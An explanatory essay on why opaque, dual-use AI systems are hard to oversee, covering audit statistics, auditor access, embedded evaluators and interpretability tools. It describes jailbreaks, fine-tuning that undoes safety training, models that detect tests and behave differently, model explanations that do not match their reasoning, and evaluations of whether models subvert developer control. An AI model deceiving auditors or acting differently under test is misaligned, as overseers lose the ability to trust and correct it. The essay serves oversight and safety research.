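# Why opaque AI systems with both good and harmful uses are hard to oversee

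## What opacity, dual use and oversight mean

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking and correcting AI systems and the people who run them. Developers do part of this work, and outside auditors, regulators, courts and the public do the rest. Opacity and dual use, two properties of current systems, make oversight hard. A system is opaque to an observer who does not know how it works, why it gave a particular output or what effects it has. A tool or ability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Because the two properties often occur in the same system, they are easy to mistake for a single problem.

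Software security is an everyday example. Programs contain flaws, called vulnerabilities, that let outsiders do things the makers never intended. Finding one could take a skilled researcher weeks. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding one in six hours with two free AI models and no coding experience. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, and a third party confirmed it a day after Otto reported it. Otto supposes that thousands of people are discovering they can do the same, and that some of them mean harm.

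A description of a software flaw can help someone repair it or break in through it. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, describes both uses of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla used it to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and has fixed them. The essay predicts that attackers will use the same ability to plant ransomware and steal data.

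The user of such a model also cannot tell what it has missed. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the company Echo had three leading models search the same code using the same procedure. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were each found by only one model. A clean report from any one of the three would therefore have been weak evidence that the code was sound, and its reader could not have learned from it what the other two models would have found.

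### Why nobody writes a model's rules

The models in these examples are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. A conventional program instead follows instructions that somebody wrote. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how the weights get their values in the standard case. Engineers choose the general shape of the network, give the weights starting values, and feed in examples with known answers. A loss function measures each error. For a prediction f(x) and a correct answer y, a common choice is (y − f(x))², which is zero when the prediction is right and grows quickly as the prediction gets further from y. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights many times, reducing the average loss a little each time.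 The engineers then test the network on examples they had held back, and if it does well, they usually put it to use. For a language model, the examples are at first mostly stretches of text, and the right answer is whatever comes next.

No one writes a definition of a software flaw into an AI model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training and the specific behaviours emerge from it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model's strategies are inscrutable to its developers when training ends, and that the developers do not understand how the model does most of what it does.

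A model can gain abilities that its developer did not train it to have. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic gave to a small group of companies in April 2026. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), Anthropic did not train it to find vulnerabilities. The skill came with improvements that ordinary programmers want, namely better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work unattended.

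### Opaque to whom, and why

Paul Humphreys brought the idea of opacity into philosophy through a discussion of computer simulations, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. Whether a system is a "black box" therefore depends on the person. For example, a bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided" against a credit card, while the bank's own analysts could find the reasons in an afternoon.

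*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three causes of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. The simplest is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of technical skill, since a judge may not understand code that is plain to a programmer. The third is machine learning itself. Training adjusts the weights at enormous scale to lower the loss, and nothing in the procedure pushes them towards concepts or steps that a person would recognise. Researchers study models' internals to find out how far they can nevertheless be understood.

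Distinguishing types of opacity is useful because their remedies differ. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model whose maker treats the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method when it allowed judges to keep consulting the scores with written warnings attached. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that forced disclosure would solve this problem, because any reviewer with statistical training could follow the reasoning. Disclosing a large neural network would give the reviewer billions of numbers, which would not by themselves explain its reasoning.

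Rost extends Burrell's list of forms of opacity to six and asks whether disclosure would be enough for each. It would clearly be enough only for trade secrecy. Disclosure helps partially where there is too much for reviewers to examine, as with the more than 1,250 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, each of which is reviewable on its own. It also helps partially where standards bodies turn a legal word such as "fairness" into engineering specifications out of public view. It does not help where no method of verification exists (nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but AI abilities have no equivalent), where a system behaves differently under test, or where a laboratory writes, runs and interprets its own tests. Rost rated the underlying cases alone and offers the scheme as a hypothesis. The last form also stretches the meaning of "opacity",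 because a laboratory that tests itself may know everything it needs to know but leave nobody else with standing to check. Rost more or less concedes this.

All of these concern the system and its supervision. Another kind, opacity of outcomes, concerns what people do with an output. A developer may have a complete log of a conversation about a software flaw and still not know whether the user repaired the flaw, sold it or forgot about it. This opacity is easy to overlook, perhaps because security is one of the few fields where outcomes leave a public record. Each disclosed vulnerability gets a standard identifier, a date and a severity rating, usually with the finder's name, and separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers went on to exploit. Even with those records, Mosk could count only disclosed flaws, not those that finders kept quiet, and could see when a vendor issued a repair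 but not whether users installed it. No comparable register exists for legal letters or explanations of chemistry.

### Ignorance that effort could remove

More money, time or access would remove some opacity. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in practice when a person could understand it but currently does not, because the user lacks the training, there are too many connections to go through, or the developer replaces the model before anyone has finished reviewing it. They call a system opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it. They hold that virtually every system that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways.

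That seems too hasty for the "in principle" half. One of the reasons given is that the underlying mathematics may not yet be known, but a gap that future mathematics might close is a practical one, even if closing it takes a long time.

Stein and Raidl offer a better explanation of opacity. The designers of a network have full access to the learning process and may still not understand it, so lack of access cannot be the obstacle. Stein and Raidl trace the opacity to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, every adjustment depends on the results of earlier adjustments, and the course of training is sensitive to the data. Removing these features would change the kind of learning, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. The argument is careful, but it covers only how the weights came to be what they are. An overseer who could never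 reconstruct that history might still be able to work out what the finished network does.

Deep opacity, Müller's term for opacity that even the best expert effort cannot remove, has yet another source. Müller's example is a set of personal data. Nobody can say what information people will be able to extract from it, because that depends on methods nobody has invented and on other datasets that someone may later combine with it. The point extends fairly easily to models. How people will be able to use a model depends partly on tools and knowledge outside it, some of which do not yet exist when the model is examined. This limit is permanent, but it has little to do with neural networks being hard to read, since it would also apply to a machine whose every part was labelled.

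### Two senses of dual use

In export control, dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military applications. Night-vision equipment is a standard example. Wildlife film-makers and armies both want it, and governments require manufacturers to get a licence before exporting the best of it. The term has a broader meaning in the life sciences. The World Health Organization's 2010 guidance on "dual use research of concern" covered research that aims to do good but that someone, military or not, might easily misapply to do harm.

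The two senses classify some cases differently. A criminal gang that uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is a civilian user causing harm, while a military unit that uses the same model to find and repair flaws in its own network is doing nothing harmful. From here on, "dual use" has the broad sense. "Misuse" means a person's use of a system to cause harm, and doesn't include harm that the system causes without being asked to.

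Opacity and dual use are different kinds of thing. Opacity is a lack of knowledge about a system, so a system becomes less opaque to someone as they learn more about it. Dual use is a fact about what people can do with the system, and learning more does not change it. Either can occur without the other. Chemists understand the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, very well, and it gave the world cheap fertiliser and gave Germany explosives in the First World War. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way are opaque, but these simulations have no obvious harmful use.

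In practice, opacity and dual use can make each other worse. A developer who does not know that a model has acquired an ability cannot put safeguards around it, meaning measures that limit harmful use, such as filters, trained refusals or rules about who gets access. But even if Anthropic's engineers could follow every step by which Mythos recognises an unsafe line of code, they would learn only how it finds flaws. They would learn nothing new about why someone had asked it to, because the purpose belongs to that person and not to the model.

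### Who oversees, and what they need to know

The overseers of such a model have different levels of access to it. The developer has the most, including the weights and often some record of use. An outside auditor examines the model against stated criteria and reports the result. The auditor may have only black-box access, which allows sending inputs and seeing outputs, or white-box access, which also covers the weights and internal activity. A regulator typically works from documents and whatever it has the power to demand. A court usually becomes involved last, after somebody has been hurt, and considers one case through the evidence the parties bring.

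Overseers may between them need to know what the system does, why it does it, for whom, and with what result. For the flaw-finder, this means knowing which kinds of flaw it finds and whether it can also write a working attack; what in the code led it to flag one line and pass over another; whether the user is the program's author, a paid tester or a thief; and whether the finding led to a repair or a break-in. Understanding the model better helps explain what it does and why, but it does little to identify the user or the result, because the evidence about those is in accounts, contracts and other people's computers.

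Not every overseer needs all four answers. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks accountability into information about conduct, a forum that can demand a justification, and the power to impose consequences. Imposing consequences takes authority more than insight, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system's architecture. This helps when a system does only damage. With a dual-use system, the decision is harder, because switching off the flaw-finder takes it away from Mozilla as well as from thieves. The regulator needs some idea of who was using it and what they achieved to tell whether a shutdown would leave the public better off.

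### Whether people are any more transparent

One objection to these concerns is that people are opaque too. A doctor often cannot say what prompted a correct diagnosis, and a committee's stated reasons for a decision may have little to do with how it reached that decision. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. Müller accepts much of this argument. People expect some degree of justification from one another, strict in a courtroom and relaxed in most of life, and it would be odd to expect more from a machine that does the same job.

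So the test for AI systems should be whether they have the arrangements that make opaque people tolerable, rather than whether they are completely transparent. United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* doubts that they do: a persistent person can question a flawed human judgment, appeal against it and get it overturned, but a biased algorithm may make millions of decisions a day, too many and too fast to contest in that way. This argument leaves out an advantage of scale, which is that an auditor can put the same case to a model ten thousand times with one detail changed, something no judge would agree to. But changes in the organisations that use the models strengthen the argument. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, expects organisations that adopt language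 models to redesign their procedures around them and drop steps that somebody could previously have inspected. The fair comparison is then between whole offices with and without a model, and the one with the model may have fewer steps that anyone can inspect. Performance matters too. People tolerate an inscrutable doctor who is usually right, but COMPAS, in a study that Rost cites, predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

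Human expertise has always had harmful uses too, but the experts themselves have done much of the checking, one client at a time. If a stranger asks a security tester to break into a bank, the tester can ask who the stranger is, call the bank, or refuse, and can go to prison for accepting. A model that anyone can use for free gets a few lines of text from someone it cannot identify, and faces no penalty for helping.

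## What an outside auditor can learn from testing

Nobody can punish a model for a bad answer, so people have to find its bad answers and hold somebody responsible for them. To find them, an auditor usually sends the system inputs, scores the outputs, and infers from the scores how the system will behave when the public uses it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that the publicly known voluntary audits of leading models had mostly taken this form.

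Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot ever writes working attack code for a user who says they plan to break into a hospital's computers. There are far more possible requests than anyone could send, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Some might be blunt, and others disguised as fiction or homework. Casper and colleagues warn that this kind of guessing is unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

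The chatbot's replies are harder to score than a credit-scoring tool's predictions, which an auditor can compare with what borrowers later did. Somebody has to read each reply and decide whether the code would work. When there are thousands of replies, that job often goes to another model, which also makes mistakes. The announced plan at least makes clear what counts as a failure. Without it, the same reply might help the hospital's own security staff, and the auditor could not tell from the text whether it was right or wrong.

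### What a clean result proves

Say the auditor sends 10,000 requests and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails on a fraction p of such requests and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. Statisticians conventionally rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time, and call the remaining rates the 95% confidence range. The highest rate in that range satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, that rate is about 3/n.

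If an auditor runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million public requests of the same kind would produce 30,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the limit to 100 failures in 100 million requests, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. If the scorer notices only four out of five failures, the limit after 10,000 apparently clean tests rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

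Whether such a result counts as a pass depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a rule allows at most one failure in 10,000 requests. If the law presumes that the company complies, the auditor must find enough failures to show otherwise, so the company passes after 10,000 clean tests. If the law presumes that it does not comply, the company must show that its failure rate is within the limit. It would then need about 30,000 clean tests, because 10,000 are consistent with a failure rate as high as three in 10,000.

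A presumption of compliance also rewards companies for small tests. A system that fails once in every hundred requests has a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests in a row. Cen and Alur find this incentive in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify what the auditor should presume. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, its owner has an incentive to hand over as little data as possible. The wording is also a problem because a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. An auditor who presumed fairness and examined a fair tool could collect data forever without getting a significant result.

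Real audits also check many requirements at once, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that this complicates their scheme. An auditor who tests 20 separate requirements, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system meets all 20.

### Why real use is not like the test

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests are independent and the public's requests come from the same mix as the auditor's, and in practice neither condition is met.

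A person who wants the attack code will keep asking after a refusal. If the chatbot fails at the 0.03% rate that 10,000 tests without a failure still allow, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 26% chance of getting the code, and 10,000 attempts raise the chance to 95%. A real attacker would probably do better, because each refusal gives a hint about what to try next. Once someone finds a wording that works, they may post it online, and thousands of people may then send nearly the same request. Failures therefore come in clusters, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how many will occur in the worst week.

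The mix of requests also changes over time. Users find new things to do with a model, and companies that build products on it add instructions and connect it to other software. Some companies also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A failure rate measured in March may therefore not apply to the system people are using in June. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

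For a general-purpose model, it is unclear what the right mix would be. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with tools built for one job, such as screening tenants. The developer of a screening tool can check its predictions against past cases whose outcomes are known. An auditor knows what the tool is for and what kinds of application it will receive, and a second auditor with the same data can repeat the work. A language model has learned to predict text, which is rarely what people want it for. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the scores are only loosely related to performance on real tasks.

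Before release, there is no population of requests from which to draw a fair sample of 10,000. After release, the developer's records contain that population, but it keeps changing and outsiders rarely get to sample from it.

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that harm depends on how people use a model and on the organisations around it, which an evaluator cannot see by testing the model alone. They would prefer regulators to focus on particular uses.

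The objection is stronger against attempts to predict harm than against tests of ability. If a model writes one working attack during a test, it has the ability, whatever its users later do. If it fails to write one, that proves much less, since the auditor may have asked badly. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Question-and-answer testing is therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

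### How much an auditor needs to see

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. A finite number of queries can reveal failures, but without further assumptions it cannot guarantee that there are none. Queries also test only the system as a whole. A chatbot may refuse a request because the model learned to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked the request first. An auditor who sees only the refusal won't know whether the model itself would have complied.

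An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing at wordings. Researchers used this kind of calculation to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. They worked out the attacks on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and then found that they worked on the closed models too. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether a forbidden ability is absent or only dormant, and can examine the model's internal activity, though the tools for reading that activity are still imperfect.

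Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation, code and the company's own test results. With this access, auditors can find problems that no list of questions would reveal. For example, researchers who searched popular training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also avoid repeating tests the company has already run.

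Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should get, mainly because it provides evidence that can be attributed to the system being audited. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on developers' other choices, and the same is true of a training method or a network design. Inspecting any of these gives an auditor grounds for suspicion, but only examining the trained model shows what it does, much as a crash test shows what happens to a particular car.

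Cen and Alur also find practical merits in black-box testing. It reveals few trade secrets and costs relatively little to repeat. The same test works on different companies' products and still works after a developer changes the design. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", whereas members of a human hiring committee could hide their prejudices during an audit.

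That last claim is too strong. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A dishonest company could also give the auditor access to a better-behaved version of the system than its customers get. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as an unsolved problem.

The two papers otherwise disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. One of their examples supports looking beyond such tests. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally spread emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor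 who had read the formula might have asked about the weighting years earlier.

People still disagree about how much access beyond the minimum auditors should routinely have. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because large-scale audits cannot be tailored to every system. Companies have a stake in the answer. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that input-output testing and similar methods would always be better than access to source code.

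How much an auditor can learn from sampling depends largely on the question. New York's law concerns the rates at which a hiring tool selects different groups, and sampling measures rates well. Sampling is least useful for finding out whether someone can get a model to help attack a hospital, because that depends on rare events and determined people. Casper and colleagues have the better case on dangerous abilities.

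### Explanations that nobody can check

An auditor could also ask a system for its reasons. In 2020 the computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan showed why this is little help when the system runs on somebody else's server, a difficulty they called the bouncer problem. A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race can tell each of them that their shoes are wrong. They can't see the bouncer's real rule, and the false reason can seem plausible because they may well be wearing trainers.

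A company can automate the same trick. A bank's model might refuse credit cards to people from certain districts. When an applicant asks why, the bank's software could search for a harmless rule that would have given the same answer in her case, such as a minimum income of £30,000, and report it as the reason. If she earns £28,000, she can confirm that the rule would have excluded her. Such a rule exists for any single decision, so no one can detect the lie from a single explanation.

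An auditor might detect a false explanation by comparing several. If the bank gives a card to someone from another district who earns £27,000, its stated rule cannot be the whole truth. But the bank can add conditions to its explanation, and an auditor may have to compare many cases before finding two that contradict each other. Le Merrer and Trédan built a working example of this deception and found that an observer looking for contradictions had a low chance of catching it in practical settings.

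An auditor who suspects that the system uses an applicant's district can ignore the explanations and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address. This works well, but only for suspicions the auditor already has, and people ask for explanations largely because they do not know what to suspect. White-box access helps more, provided the company can prove that the model it shows the auditor is the one that handles real applications.

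Language models can mislead in this way without anyone intending it. Casper and colleagues report that the justifications these models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind those decisions. An auditor who asks why a model refused one request and answered another may therefore get a fluent explanation that has little to do with the cause.

### Auditors inside the company

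The usual objection to giving auditors deeper access is that the model could leak. A stolen copy would hurt the owner and reach people the owner had kept out. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk. A company can run an auditor's programs on its own servers, so that the weights stay there, or give the auditor a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors work under legal duties of confidentiality.

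AI companies began moving in this direction in 2026. From mid-February to mid-March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal models. Other reviews remained much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of an August report using only the report itself. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

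In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reports that they have desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools.

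In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, explains what such a team can see that a remote tester can't. Apollo points out that a model may do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to its alerts. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because these arose earlier in development.

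OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists their questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other three. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

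Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on every request for further access, but Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace, but it does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

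The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these limits. Companies bring evaluators inside largely to give them access to models before release. Under these terms, the public will hear only about models that outsiders can already test, though Transluce will have seen more of the evidence about those models.

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers who know that something is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

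OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad to see credible organisations doing the work, but he also thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise.

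Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes the arrangement at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. The comparison with banking fails here, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. But this objection is about power, and METR could learn a great deal without having any. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

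Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a six-week visit and open-ended access to internal tools can both count as an outside audit, and the public will need to know each audit's terms to judge how much to trust its conclusions.

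### What auditors leave out of their reports

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help people who mean harm. Its evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

The best proof that a model can break into hospital computers is a record of it doing so, including the request that worked and the steps that followed. An attacker could use the same record as instructions. An audit report can therefore be dual-use itself, and the more complete its evidence, the more useful it is to both overseers and attackers.

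When a company redacts a passage and says it did so for safety, readers cannot check whether the passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. An evaluator who has seen the original can tell them whether the cut affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but that is somewhat better than having to trust the company.

Computer security experts have long been suspicious of this kind of secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this suspicion to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should be safe even if it fell into enemy hands. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and secrecy keeps away people who might have helped repair it. Publishing the flaw pressures the designer to fix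 it and teaches other designers to avoid it.

The main example is anonymised data. Organisations once published records such as Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing the names protected the people in them. Researchers then showed publicly that they could identify some of those people. Others had voiced doubts for years, but practice changed only after these demonstrations. The example is also a warning for advocates of openness, since nobody could take the published records back.

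Security researchers mostly follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors borrow this idea by including time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

The case against secrecy applies well to safeguards. If a filter works only while its list of forbidden words stays secret, attackers will discover the list by trying words, and the public will have been relying on a weak filter without knowing it. The case applies less well to dangerous abilities, because coordinated disclosure depends on a fix. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw in Firefox and users have installed the new version, publishing the details does little harm. If an auditor finds that a model gives good instructions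 for making a poison, the developer can train the model to refuse, but the instructions will still work, so publishing them will be unsafe however long the auditor waits.

Hall and colleagues note a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because its flaws are similarly hard to fix. They also observe that security researchers have overwhelmingly defended tools such as encrypted messaging, even though criminals use them. The researchers argue that these tools also protect journalists and dissidents, and that studying them is the way to learn how to limit the harm. But Hall and colleagues say the parallel with AI is limited and the right answer depends on context.

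They also identify a reason for secrecy that has no good counterpart in computer security. When people know which measure will decide something important, they work to improve their score on it, and it stops being a good guide. An auditor who publishes every test question may find that the next model has learned the answers. Keeping some questions secret is therefore easier to defend than keeping a filter's design secret, since publishing the questions ruins them, whereas a sound filter should still work after its design is known.

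An auditor could report that a model produced working attacks in, say, 40 of 200 attempts, and describe how the attempts were chosen and scored, without publishing the attacks. Someone independent of both the company and the auditor would still have to see the attacks, or readers would have to trust the auditor's count.

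## What looking inside a model adds

An auditor who gets working attacks from a model in 40 of 200 attempts does not know why the other 160 failed. The model may lack the skill, it may have recognised the requests as harmful, or it may have detected the test. How much a determined attacker could get from the model depends on which explanation is right. Interpretability researchers try to tell such explanations apart by studying the calculations behind a model's answers.

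A language model splits text into short pieces and represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers of calculation change the list in turn, and the last layer converts it into a prediction of the next piece. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The model computes new activations for each request, using the same weights. An auditor with white-box access can record all the activations, but working out what they represent is hard.

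### Three concepts in two numbers

Inside a model, a concept often seems to correspond to a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers. This is harder to interpret than if each number stood for one concept. A list of numbers has room for more directions than it has numbers, so a model can store more concepts than it has numbers, which is called superposition.

Suppose a model has only two numbers for recording whether a request involves computer code, a hospital or the French language. It could give each concept an arrow of length one, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

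- code: (1, 0)
- hospital: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

A request that involves only a hospital produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). To check for a concept, a later layer can multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's arrow and add the results. This gives 1 for hospital, −0.5 for code and −0.5 for French. If the layer treats negative results as zero, it correctly detects only the hospital. An auditor who looked only at the first activation would see −0.5 and could not tell a hospital from French. That activation helps represent all three concepts, and the hospital concept is spread over both activations.

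A request about a hospital's code produces the sum of two arrows, (0.5, 0.87). Code and hospital now each score 0.5, half of what they should. If the request is also in French, the three arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same result as a request involving none of the concepts. The scheme therefore works only when the concepts rarely occur together. Large models have much more room. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, uses lists of 8,192 numbers, and two random arrows in a space that size typically overlap by about 0.01. Such a model could store far more concepts than there are numbers in each list, with only a little interference.

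Researchers disagree about how much real models do this. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped find the original example in 2019, in an image model where a signal for cars seemed to spread into units for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that this was a misreading, because nothing later in the model recovers the car from the mix. Cammarata takes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, to suggest that roughly 90% of its units have one main job if positive and negative activity count separately, but warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such findings apply to their unpublished designs, though some probably do. Even if every unit had a clear job, an auditor would still have to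 work out how huge numbers of them combine to produce one answer.

### The main tools

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle the concepts. Its input is activations from a large collection of text. During training it builds a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and learns to rewrite each set of activations h as a sum of a few of them. It does this by minimising

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

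where fᵢ, which is never negative, is the amount of direction i. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary. With the right three directions, the autoencoder could rewrite (0.5, 0.87) as one part code and one part hospital, which corrects the half-strength scores. It could do nothing with (0, 0).

The output is a list of active dictionary entries with labels, and the labels can be wrong. A person or another model writes each label based on the texts that activate the entry most strongly, but the entry may also respond to other things. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the dictionary can also have unpredictable gaps. An auditor who finds no entry for deception has therefore learned little about whether the model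 deceives.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' alternative describes a model's activations in ordinary prose. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the finished versions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, so given a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, so the researchers look for claims that recur across neighbouring words.

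A probe is much simpler. A researcher might collect 1,000 requests that involve a hospital and 1,000 that don't, record the model's activations for each, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe then estimates the probability that a new request involves a hospital. If it does well on fresh examples, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. The probe may also have learned an incidental difference between the two groups, such as the hospital requests being longer. Developers also run probes on live traffic to catch misuse, and a probe can be useful for that without explaining how the model works.

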